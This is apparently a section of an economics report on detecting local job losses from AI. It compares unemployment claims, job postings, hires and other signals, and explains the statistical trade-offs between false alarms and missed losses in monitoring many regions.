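The tracker is least informative about young workers, the group that payroll data suggest is doing worst. Its charts leave out claimants under 26 because there are too few of them for reliable figures, though the downloadable data include them. Hyman and colleagues found no unusual rise in exposed claims among the younger workers who do file, which they consider unsurprising because young people are less likely to claim.

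Self-employed people, including gig workers, are missing from the data too, so a freelance translator who loses every client to AI won't appear. Neither will people who are disqualified by their immigration status, don't know about the benefits, give up looking for work, or quickly find another job, even one that pays much less.

To protect privacy, the state withholds figures for groups with very few claims, so the tracker may not show job losses in a small region. It also doesn't yet show combinations such as graduates in the Bay Area, although Hyman and colleagues say future versions may include breakdowns within regions, industries and education groups.

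### The order in which signs should appear

Unemployment claims are only one of several possible signs of job losses, and in a hiring freeze they may never rise. Suppose a region has 10,000 customer service workers. Each month 3% of them leave, and employers hire 300 people to replace them. Employers then decide AI can do some of the work and cut hiring by a fifth, to 240 a month.

Job postings should fall by about a fifth almost immediately. Hires fall once employers have filled the jobs they had already advertised. Searches for customer service work also take longer, but this becomes measurable only after people have been searching for a while. Employment falls slowly, by 0.6% in the first month, about 3% after six months and 6% after a year. Labor force participation also falls if people who can't find work eventually stop looking. Local spending and tax receipts fall last, because they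 depend on how much income the region has lost in total.

| Sign | When it should move after employers need fewer people | What can be read by place now |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Within weeks | Cities, by occupation, within days |
| Hires | One to three months | Counties, by industry and age, about nine months late |
| Length of job search | Several months | Little below the national level for exposed occupations |
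| Initial claims | Within a week or two of layoffs, but perhaps never in a hiring freeze | States weekly; 14 California regions monthly, by AI exposure |
| Employment | Builds up over months or years | Counties by industry, about five months late; metropolitan areas by occupation, almost a year late |
| Participation | A year or more | Larger areas, once a year |
| Local spending and tax receipts | Last | Many counties and cities, but not by workers' occupation |

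This order is inferred from how hiring works, because nobody has yet traced an AI job loss through all seven signs in one place. It assumes that employers cut hiring first. If they announce layoffs instead, a WARN notice may come first, and claims may rise before job postings change.

When job postings in occupations exposed to AI fall but unemployment claims stay flat, employers are probably leaving jobs unfilled. When claims from those occupations rise too, employers are probably also laying people off. If postings and claims change by the same amount in less exposed occupations, a general slump is the more likely cause.

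### Job postings in Texas

The most detailed state-level study of the earliest sign, a change in job postings, covers Texas. Dodini and Smith of the Dallas Fed used postings that the data company Lightcast collects from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites. They estimated the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can automate from what people use Claude for. They then compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry, so that a slump across the technology industry wouldn't produce a difference between them.

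For every ten-point difference in the share of automatable tasks, postings for the more exposed occupation had fallen by an extra 5% by the end of 2023 and by about 8% in early 2025. If two occupations in an industry were ten points apart and each had 1,000 postings before ChatGPT's release, and the less exposed one still had 1,000 in early 2025, the other would have about 920.

Ten points is a big difference on this scale. A medical records technician scores only about 5%, and the average advertisement scores around 4%, judging by other figures in the study. The estimated effect on all online postings in Texas is therefore much smaller, a reduction of 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

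Dodini and Smith also checked whether new companies that use AI from the start could explain the fall in job advertisements. They followed firms that were advertising throughout the period and found declines of similar size, reaching 8% to 9% by early 2026. These firms shifted their advertisements toward jobs that are harder to automate. Fewer than half of typical advertisements ask for more than two years' experience, so the fall probably hurts beginners most.

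The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reached a different conclusion using Lightcast's national data and another of Anthropic's exposure measures. Postings for more exposed occupations had begun falling behind before ChatGPT's release, with no clear break afterward. The gap stopped widening after 2023, though it would be expected to keep growing if AI were gradually replacing people. Postings for junior jobs in exposed occupations did not fall more than those for senior jobs.

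Both studies find that employers are advertising less for AI-exposed occupations than for others, but they reach different conclusions about whether AI is the reason. Differences between Texas and the country don't explain this, because Dodini and Smith got similar results for the whole United States. The Texas method accounts better for industry slumps, but the New York result is a good reason not to attribute the entire fall in job ads since 2022 to AI.

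Total job postings can hide losses in particular occupations. In a March 2026 note, the Federal Reserve found that AI did not drive the national slowdown in postings, even modestly. But the analysis combined all the jobs each firm or industry advertised, so a company that replaced ten advertisements for clerks with ten for electricians would show no change. The researchers say some groups of workers may still be having an unusually hard time.

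### Hires and the length of the job search

A fall in job postings matters to workers only if fewer people get jobs. To check this, Anthropic used the federal household survey to calculate the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. About 2% started one in occupations that Claude doesn't cover at all, and that share stayed steady. The share starting one in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline.

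Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in jobs they already had, found other work or gone back to school.

Young people can also be hurt when job openings fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) compared five possible causes of their worsening prospects between April 2023 and December 2025. The general fall in job openings accounted for the largest share of the changes in their employment, unemployment and labor force participation. Demand for AI-related jobs also played a meaningful part, particularly for new graduates.

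The length of job searches is harder to track locally. Researchers have found longer searches nationally among workers exposed to AI, but the household survey includes few unemployed people from any one occupation and city. California's tracker doesn't measure search length either, because it counts new claims and not how long people stay on benefits.

### Anthropic's unemployment gap

In March 2026, Anthropic chose unemployment as the main outcome to monitor. Its researchers argued that unemployment measures harm more directly than job postings, because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one. A fall in postings for one role might mean only that employers are advertising a related one instead.

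The method compares the quarter of workers in the most exposed occupations with the 30% whose occupations have zero observed exposure. Unemployed people in the household survey report their last job, so researchers can assign them to a group too. The calculation is a difference-in-differences:

change in the gap = (Uₑ − U₀ now) − (Uₑ − U₀ before ChatGPT)

Uₑ is the unemployment rate of the workers most exposed to AI, and U₀ is the rate of unexposed workers. If Uₑ rises from 3% to 3.8% and U₀ rises from 5% to 5.4%, the gap Uₑ − U₀ goes from −2 to −1.6 percentage points, an increase of 0.4 points.

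The actual change was small and not statistically significant. Anthropic estimates that the method could detect a change of about one percentage point, enough to notice a white-collar recession in which the exposed group's unemployment doubled from 3% to 6%. But that group is a quarter of American workers, roughly 40 million people, so the method could miss a rise in unemployment of fewer than about 400,000 people.

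An early-warning system that compares unemployment among workers exposed and unexposed to AI could miss large job losses. If AI raised unemployment equally in both groups, for example because people who lost office jobs spent less in restaurants, the gap between them wouldn't change. New graduates who have never had a job have no last occupation, so they belong to neither group. People who stop looking for work drop out of both.

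Even if young workers lost jobs to AI, the national unemployment rate would barely change. Atkinson and Yamco, also at the Dallas Fed, calculated that if every job lost by young workers in the most exposed occupations since November 2022 had turned into unemployment, the rate would have risen by 0.1 percentage points.

Anthropic updated the analysis in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that its head of economics, Peter McCrory, still found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, though hiring of young people into exposed jobs had softened. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Both could turn out to be right, since the unemployment gap measures only what has already happened.

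The method can't yet be used for individual cities, because the household survey's local samples are too small.

### Employment, participation and local spending

The later signs are clearer evidence of harm but arrive too late for a quick response. Employment in occupations exposed to AI shows the accumulated effect of fewer hires and more layoffs, and county figures by industry can show where insurance or software jobs are shrinking. Labor force participation was the most revealing sign in places affected by Chinese imports and robots, because most people who lost jobs there left the labor force.

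Sales tax receipts are available for many counties and cities, and would fall if enough people lost their paychecks, including freelancers and others who never file an unemployment claim. But receipts also depend on prices, tourism and online shopping, and a software town may collect more tax because shares and profits are rising, even while its young residents can't find work. Tax receipts can show that a place has become poorer, but not that AI is the cause.

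Job postings are the quickest source for monitoring a particular city today, and regional unemployment claims are the best check on layoffs. Only California publishes those claims by AI exposure every month, but other states could copy its tracker if their claim records include usable occupation data. The biggest remaining gap is timely local data on hires by occupation, which analysts could use to confirm a hiring freeze months before it had much effect on employment.

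## How often would monitoring miss a loss or raise a false alarm?

Monitoring hundreds of local labor markets for AI job losses will produce both false alarms, when ordinary variation looks like a loss, and missed losses, when a real loss is too small to stand out from that variation. Analysts who require stronger evidence raise fewer false alarms but miss more losses. Waiting for more data reduces both errors but delays the warning.

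### Why most alarms would be false

If analysts test unemployment claims in all 722 mainland commuting zones at the usual 5% level, chance alone will set off an alarm in one unaffected zone in 20. They would flag about 36 zones even if AI had eliminated no jobs.

Suppose AI has cut jobs in ten zones and the test has 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. The analysts flag eight of the ten zones, plus about 36 of the other 712. Officials who respond to every alarm will find a real loss in only 18% of cases.

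That percentage depends on how common real losses are. If AI had cut jobs in 200 zones, the same test would produce 160 real alarms and 26 false ones. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* explains that an alarm is uninformative without an estimate of how likely it is to be real.

Repeating the test each month raises the chance of a false alarm. If chance variation were independent from month to month, 46% of unaffected zones would have at least one false alarm within a year.

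State data already produce false alarms of this kind. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises more than 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the past year. Axios (2023) reported that some states can trigger the rule while the national economy is sound, because state surveys are small and some states depend on a few industries. Most commuting zones are smaller and less diversified than states.

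### Stricter thresholds

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before flagging a zone. The table shows how this affects detection of the ten real losses, with the same test and data.

| Chance of a false alarm in each unaffected zone | False alarms | Real losses detected, out of ten | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 8.0 | 18% |
| 1% | 7 | 5.6 | 44% |
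| 0.1% | 0.7 | 2.7 | 79% |
| 0.007% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 95% |

The last row uses a significance threshold of 5% divided by 722, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole country below about 5%. Almost every alarm is then real, but analysts miss nine in ten losses until they have more data.

Public health agencies face the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms when they monitor hospital visits for outbreaks. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* compared several detection algorithms on 64 small outbreaks. Cutting one algorithm's false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 0.8% lowered the share of outbreaks it detected from 96.9% to 26.6% and raised its average delay from 3.8 to 21.7 days, counting each missed outbreak as 28 days. At the stricter setting, the best algorithm still detected 93.8% of outbreaks, with a delay of 8.6 days, so a better method can avoid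 many of the extra misses.

Even then, faster detection can bring frequent false alarms. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, automated monitoring regularly detected the outbreak before doctors diagnosed it only when it was set to allow about one false alarm every ten days, and it gained about a day.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

Instead of trying to avoid every false alarm, analysts can limit the false-discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, set out the standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg devised. For 722 zones and a limit of 10%, it works like this:

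1. Calculate each zone's p-value, the chance of a rise at least that large if nothing had changed.
2. Rank the zones from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the last rank i at which the p-value is no more than (i ÷ 722) × 0.10.
4. Flag that zone and every zone with a smaller p-value.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00005, 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0005 and 0.0012. Their limits are 0.00014, 0.00028, 0.00042, 0.00055 and 0.00069. The fourth zone is the last one within its limit, so analysts flag the first four, including the second, whose p-value is slightly above its limit. The strictest threshold in the table would have flagged only one. But analysts would need more data before flagging a zone with a p-value of 0.02, which would count as significant if it were the only zone tested.

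The guarantee applies to a single check, but monitoring involves many. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, proved that the guarantee can't hold for someone who keeps monitoring until an alarm sounds, if the method is bound to raise a false alarm eventually. When nothing has changed anywhere, the alarm they stop at is always false.

They propose dividing the accepted error rate by the expected length of monitoring. An analyst who plans to watch for 60 months and accepts a 10% error rate would set the limit at 0.10 ÷ 60, or about 0.0017 a month. If AI caused no job losses anywhere, the first false alarm would then come after at least 600 months on average. They also point out that identifying which places changed can take more evidence than showing that something changed somewhere.

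### Requiring several signs to agree

Suppose analysts flag a zone only when job postings fall and claims rise, testing each at the 5% level with 80% power. If the errors in the two series are unrelated, both tests will give false alarms in only 0.25% of unaffected zones, or about two. The analysts will still detect about six of the ten real losses, more than twice as many as with a single, equally reliable test.

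Research on recessions supports combining signs. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, found that some combinations of unemployment and job vacancies detected the 15 American recessions since 1929 without error, while none of the 4,356 methods tried using unemployment alone did. The combination Michaillat now uses gives a first warning 2.2 months after a recession begins, on average, and a final one after 2.8 months.

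Even so, when Michaillat tested the method on years it had not been fitted to, it falsely signaled a recession during the 2023–2024 hiring slowdown. Michaillat could set thresholds using 15 past recessions, but nobody has a comparable list of confirmed local AI job losses.

A rule that requires both signs delays detection, because analysts must wait for the slower one. It would also miss any hiring freeze that doesn't raise claims.

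Monitors could also require the same sign to persist before raising an alarm. Zou, Karr and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks*, tested such rules on emergency-room visits in Indiana. A rule that required one day of evidence raised an alarm in one region on January 21, 2008, which was probably false. Requiring two consecutive days delayed the alarm to January 26 or 27, depending on the threshold. With monthly claims data, each extra confirmation would delay an alarm by a month.

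National recession indicators can't simply be reused to detect local job losses from AI. *A New Labor Market Stress Indicator* (Garimella, Jordá and Singh, 2025) uses state unemployment claims to measure how widespread and how deep labor market trouble is. The San Francisco Fed (2025) recommends this approach partly because it separates recessions from temporary or localized disruptions. Monitoring for local AI losses needs to find the localized disruptions that such an indicator filters out.

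### Pooling similar zones

Twenty insurance towns might each show a rise in claims too small to stand out, while their average rise is clearly too large to be chance. In medicine, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a statistically significant benefit, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, report that doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value because most of the trials looked inconclusive.

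Analysts can also pool partially, which keeps a separate estimate for each zone:

pooled estimate = w × (the zone's own change) + (1 − w) × (average change in similar zones)

The weight w is larger when a zone has more data or when similar zones differ a lot. If claims rise 10% in one town and 2% in towns like it, and w is 0.5, the estimate for that town is 6%. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that moving estimates toward each other this way can remove the need for stricter thresholds.

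Pooling makes a loss harder to detect in a town that is hit alone. The town's estimate moves toward that of its unaffected neighbors, so the loss must be larger or continue longer to stand out. Pooling too widely can hide the start of a problem altogether. Zou and colleagues merged Indiana's counties into 11 regional labor markets because many counties had days with no flu cases. They found that agencies relying on statewide totals would have missed the start of the 2009 outbreak around Indianapolis.

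### How long a real loss stays hidden

If a zone normally has 400 new unemployment claims a week, chance alone makes the count vary by about 20, the square root of 400. A 10% rise adds 40 claims, twice the typical variation. An ordinary week will occasionally look like that, so one high week proves little. Over four weeks, the rise adds 160 claims to an expected 1,600, while chance variation grows only to 40. Chance almost never produces a rise four times the typical variation.

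In general, the strength of the evidence is:

r × √(N × k)

r is the proportional rise, N is the normal number of claims a week, and k is the number of weeks. Getting the same evidence of a 10% rise would take 40 weeks in a zone with 40 claims a week. Getting it for a 5% rise in the larger zone would take 16 weeks.

With the strictest threshold in the table, the 10% rise in the larger zone has about a 4% chance of setting off an alarm after one week, 57% after four weeks and 85% after six. These figures assume that claims vary only by chance. Storms, holidays and plant closures also affect claims, so real delays would be longer.

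Gandy and Lau use a running total called a CUSUM chart. Each period, analysts add the amount by which the latest figure exceeds a cutoff, or subtract the amount by which it falls short, but never let the total go below zero. Small rises that persist eventually push the total over a threshold, which triggers an alarm. In a simulated example, a shift the size of one typical variation began in period 20 and triggered the alarm in period 33. Gandy and Lau also cap the total so that it falls soon after conditions return to normal. With the cap, the alarm ended six periods after the shift did, compared with 26 periods without it.

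### "No effect found" and "no effect"

When a study finds no significant change, AI may have had little effect, or the study may have been too imprecise to detect it. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that needed 1,800 patients but had 100, giving it a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers were looking for. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the cure rates could have differed by up to 20 percentage points within the margin of error.

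Economists also mistake a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there is none. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* re-examined the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from leading journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed lenient tests of whether the effect was practically zero.

A finding of no effect can be informative when the margin of error is narrow, because it then rules out all but small losses. Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, argues that in large data sets such a finding is often more informative than a statistically significant one. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compares countries by AI hiring, but its test could reliably detect only effects larger than any that researchers have documented for earlier waves of automation. A finding of no effect from that test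 would be only weak evidence that AI had no effect.

### What the national results rule out

Several studies of the whole country have found no clear fall in employment in AI-exposed occupations. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a loss those results could still be hiding. They measure it by q, the response of employment to the time people spend working with AI:

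change in an occupation's log employment = −q × (share of its work time done with AI)

A small change in log employment is almost equal to the percentage change in employment. If people do 10% of an occupation's work with AI and q is 0.36, employment falls by about 3.6%.

One benchmark for q is full conversion, in which employers turn all the time that workers save into fewer jobs. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI and reported saving between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. Each 100 hours of AI use therefore saved roughly 35 hours, so full conversion corresponds to a q of about 0.35.

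Meng and Chen re-estimated two earlier comparisons using the federal household survey, and neither new estimate rules out full conversion. The first follows a design by the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, and covers early 2022 to early 2026. It allows a q of up to 0.39, above the full-conversion benchmark of 0.36 for the same dates. The second is based on work by Bharat Chandar of Stanford and covers late 2022 to early 2025. It allows a q of up to 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35.

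In the central estimates, employment grew slightly faster in the exposed groups than in the comparison groups, by about 1.3% in the first comparison and 0.6% in the second, which doesn't suggest that employers cut jobs. But the margins of error also include a relative fall of about 5%.

The first result is close. An earlier calculation that adjusted for the 2015–2019 trend seemed to exclude full conversion, but that exclusion disappeared when Meng and Chen increased the number of random resamples from 499 to almost two million. The limit is now 0.38. Partial conversion is much easier to reconcile with the data. If employers turned half the saved time into job cuts, q would be about 0.18, far below either limit.

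They also used the government's occupational estimates to compare employment growth across 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI grew about 0.7% less, with a margin of error from 2.2% less to 0.8% more. This result doesn't rule out full conversion either. The standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller for it to do that. Halving a standard error normally takes about four times as much data, and researchers can't increase the number of occupations.

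These limits depend on several assumptions:

- Employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation.
- AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's observed exposure score.
- The people in the time-use survey resemble those in the employment data.
- Nothing else affects exposed occupations differently, and job losses in one group don't change employment in another.

The assumption that hours of AI use rise in proportion to exposure looks weakest. Across 22 broad occupation groups, hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as that assumption implies, though the estimate is imprecise. If AI use differs less between exposed and unexposed occupations than assumed, the employment data rule out even less. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose some of their methods after seeing results.

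### What finer data gain and lose

Finer data make a concentrated loss easier to see. Suppose 120 of the zone's 400 weekly claims normally come from highly exposed occupations, and all 40 extra claims come from those occupations. The rise is twice the typical variation in the zone's total claims, but 3.7 times the typical variation in claims from exposed workers, which is about 11.

Splitting the data further helps only if the loss is concentrated in some of the resulting groups. If the 40 extra claims are spread evenly over five equal age groups, each group gains eight on a base of 24. That is only 1.6 times its typical variation, so the loss is harder to see in any one group. Small groups also give more false alarms. *The Inequality of Recession* reports that unemployment among groups such as racial minorities and less-educated workers often rises before a recession, but also rises when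 no recession follows.

Monitoring smaller groups also requires more tests. Dividing 722 zones into 22 occupation groups and five age groups gives 79,420 cells, and testing each at the 5% level would produce nearly 4,000 false alarms even if there were no real losses. Analysts can avoid most of these by choosing a few groups before looking at the results, such as young customer service workers in the 20 most exposed zones. Those 20 tests would produce one false alarm on average.

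Meng and Chen recommend collecting data on hours of AI use in each occupation. Researchers would then not have to assume that exposure scores predict AI use, and could compare job losses with the time AI actually saves.
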